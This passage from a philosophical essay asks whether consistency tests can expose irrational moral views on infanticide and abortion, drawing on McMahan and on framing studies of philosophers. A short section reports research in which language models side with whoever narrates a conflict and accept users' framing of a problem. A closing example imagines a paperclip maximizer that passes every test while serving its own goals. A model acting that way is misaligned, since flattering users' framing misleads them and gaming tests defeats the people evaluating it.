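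Some people fall back on the fact that babies are human. McMahan asks them to imagine a chimpanzee with a few human genes that give it the intelligence of an adult human, and a human with a few chimpanzee genes that give it the mind of a dull chimpanzee. If being human is what matters, only the second has the moral status of a person. One could instead say that being human and having a humanlike mind are each enough for that status. McMahan calls this claim coherent but arbitrary. A moderate Humean can agree that it is coherent but has no grounds for judging anyone less rational for being arbitrary.

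McMahan concludes that any consistent and minimally credible set of beliefs about abortion, infanticide and animals will include some that seem wrong. He still thinks there is seldom a good enough reason for infanticide, because the baby would lose a long life and others can share the burden of its care.

In *Beyond Infanticide*, Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller (2018) criticize theories on which a being has a serious right to life only if it has fairly advanced mental capacities. Critics used to think they could refute these theories by pointing out that they permit infanticide, but several defenders now accept that result. Rodger and his colleagues reply that the theories also permit taking healthy infants' organs, experimenting on them, and killing them for their sex or skin color. McMahan had already conceded, with "considerable unease", that it might be permissible to use the organs of orphaned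 newborns to save other children.

Defenders can dismiss people's horror at these acts or try to explain why the acts are wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that infanticide is wrong because it would weaken people's kindness toward infants, and that this kindness benefits society. *Beyond infanticide* rejects explanations of this kind because the acts seem wrong in themselves, even when they don't harm society.

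This reply works on people who share the horror. If it made Nora 95 percent sure, instead of 60, that killing a newborn because of an abnormality is never permissible, her odds would fall from 6 to 1 to about 1 to 2, and she would give up her acceptance of late abortion instead. But someone who trusts the theory more than the reaction can accept the unwelcome results without contradiction. A tester who judged that person irrational would again be grading values or intuitions.

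### Valuing infants for their own sake

Someone who values babies for their own sake can also reply that a fetus becomes a baby when it is born. She then rejects the claim that location can't matter, and her remaining beliefs are consistent.

But she has to keep this value even in awkward cases. McMahan expects that doctors will one day be able to keep a fetus alive outside the womb at 20 weeks, before it can be conscious. She would then have to forbid killing such a fetus in an incubator while allowing the abortion of an identical one.

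She would also have to protect anencephalic babies, who are born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness and usually die within days. In 1995 the American Medical Association briefly supported taking these babies' organs before they died to save other children. If she agrees with that position because the babies can never be conscious, consciousness is part of what she cares about, and she has to explain why a conscious fetus doesn't count.

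Her reactions to other decisions about babies can also reveal a conflict. A hospital ethics committee consulted McMahan about a fetus with Down's syndrome and a heart defect that would kill the child within a year unless surgeons operated. The other members thought it acceptable for the parents to refuse the operation after the birth. McMahan pointed out that nobody would accept this if the child did not have Down's syndrome, or if doctors had found the defect when the child was one or two. Someone who agrees with the committee but says she values newborns as much as older children has a conflict to resolve.

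Another drawback of her reply is that it gives people who don't care about babies no reason to start. Anyone can also give the same kind of reply, including Parfit's within-a-mile altruist, who can say that he values people who live nearby for their own sake. A tester who accepts this reply from everybody will never find an inconsistency, so the tester needs evidence that the value also guides the person when nobody is arguing about it.

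### Rewording the same case

Some consistency tests don't rely on a disputed principle. A tester can describe one case in two ways and see whether the verdict changes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

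One scenario was Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem with new numbers. Participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Some read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. The table combines their answers with the answers to a similar scenario about a nuclear accident.

| | Chose the gamble when the options described deaths | Chose the gamble when the options described lives saved |
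|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

Each participant read one randomly assigned wording, so the gap implies that at least about 47 percent of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other.

The order of the questions also affected people's ratings. Participants rated how good or bad it would be to flip the switch and to push the stranger in versions of the two trolley cases. When the switch came first, 24 percent of participants gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45 percent when the push came first.

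Half the participants were asked to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but wording and order influenced them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they had a stable opinion, did no better than other philosophers, although these groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

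The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people's answers to the disease problem may be reasonable. They might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, which would make the certain option better in one version than in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each participant also answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and answering the first problem shifted their answers to the second toward the ones they had just given. This shouldn't have happened if people were responding only to what the words meant.

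A rewording test assumes that people don't care about the difference between "saved" and "die" for its own sake, as Mamou pointed out. But a tester can easily check this by showing someone both versions and asking whether the difference should matter. People who say it shouldn't, but whose answers changed anyway, have failed by their own standard.

Even so, a test can detect real mistakes without separating good reasoners from bad ones. Philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, yet the wording of the questions affected their answers about as much as it affected those of other academics. The comparison group was also highly educated, so the test might still separate good reasoners from bad ones in the wider population.

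Research on language models suggests that passing may not mean much either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's choices between pairs of wrongs form a consistent ranking and presents every pair in both orders. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial changes to a story had fairly little effect on four models' verdicts, but that changing its point of view had a large effect.

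*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to be consistent in moral argument. After training, its verdicts stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of presentation. But when they described a conflict from each side, its verdicts favored the narrator both times in 44 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent before training. It also accepted users' framing of a problem slightly more often. A person could likewise learn to give consistent answers without getting better at judging whether a story is one-sided.

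### Questions that people with different values can answer

Another approach is to ask questions that have the same correct answer whatever a person values. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, Yudkowsky argues that someone who wants to legalize dangerous products should readily admit that some buyers will die. The admission doesn't settle whether to legalize the products, since other considerations may matter more. A tester could ask supporters of a total ban on infanticide whether the ban would prolong some babies' suffering, and ask opponents whether a permissive law would lead to the deaths of some children who would have had good lives. People who deny an obvious downside of their position are letting their values distort their beliefs.

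A tester can also ask people to state the best argument against their own view, and have someone who holds the opposing view judge whether they stated it fairly. A good answer shows that a person can examine an argument without first deciding whether they like its conclusion. In *Why Pro-Life Arguments Still Are Not Convincing*, Räsänen (2018) relies on the difference between criticizing an argument and rejecting its conclusion. He had criticized arguments against infanticide, but he insisted that he had not claimed there was nothing wrong with killing healthy newborns. A tester who treated his criticism as a defense of infanticide would have misread him. This test also has a weakness, because an articulate person may state an argument well without being able to weigh it.

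Moral questions can also test whether people separate morality from law. A doctor might think it right to end the life of one dying baby in great pain, yet oppose legalizing such acts because other doctors would make mistakes. Someone else might think a certain kind of abortion wrong but expect that a ban would only drive women to unsafe clinics. A tester can ask people what evidence would change their view of the law but not their view of the act. Those who can't imagine any may be treating the two questions as one, but they may also have a reason, such as the belief that the law should forbid every wrongful killing.

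All these tests weaken once people know the expected answers. Suppose that 60 percent of careful people and 20 percent of careless ones would pass a new test, so that passing has a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of those who would have failed memorize the expected answer, 80 percent of careful people and 60 percent of careless ones will pass, and the ratio drops to about 1.3.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* reports something similar. After seeing four examples of good answers, an untrained version of the model gave steadier verdicts under reordering than the trained model did, and took both narrators' sides less often. But it accepted users' framing in 29 percent of posts, up from 5 percent without the examples. Testers can make memorizing harder by inventing new cases, as McMahan did with his chimpanzees.

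### What each view of rationality allows a test to show

For a Humean, a verdict on infanticide never counts against anyone's rationality by itself, but a test can expose false beliefs, ineffective means and, for moderate Humeans, conflicting preferences. Scanlon could say that someone who sincerely sees no reason to spare a baby is badly mistaken but not irrational.

In Parfit's view, a moral verdict can count directly against someone's rationality. But because he left open whether rationality requires concern for others, his arguments don't justify failing either DonGeddis or George. Pearce could say that people who are indifferent to a baby's pain don't understand what it feels like, but that would not apply to someone who defends only painless killing.

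If Gewirth's argument worked and his principle covered infants, defending infanticide could be self-contradictory, and DonGeddis would have graded the test backward. But many people who condemn infanticide and accept abortion would also fail, because the principle would cover most fetuses too.

A test that works on people might reveal nothing about the values of other minds. A paperclip maximizer could pass all the consistency tests, admit every awkward fact, and fairly state both sides of the argument about infanticide, then choose whichever verdict would lead to more paperclips.
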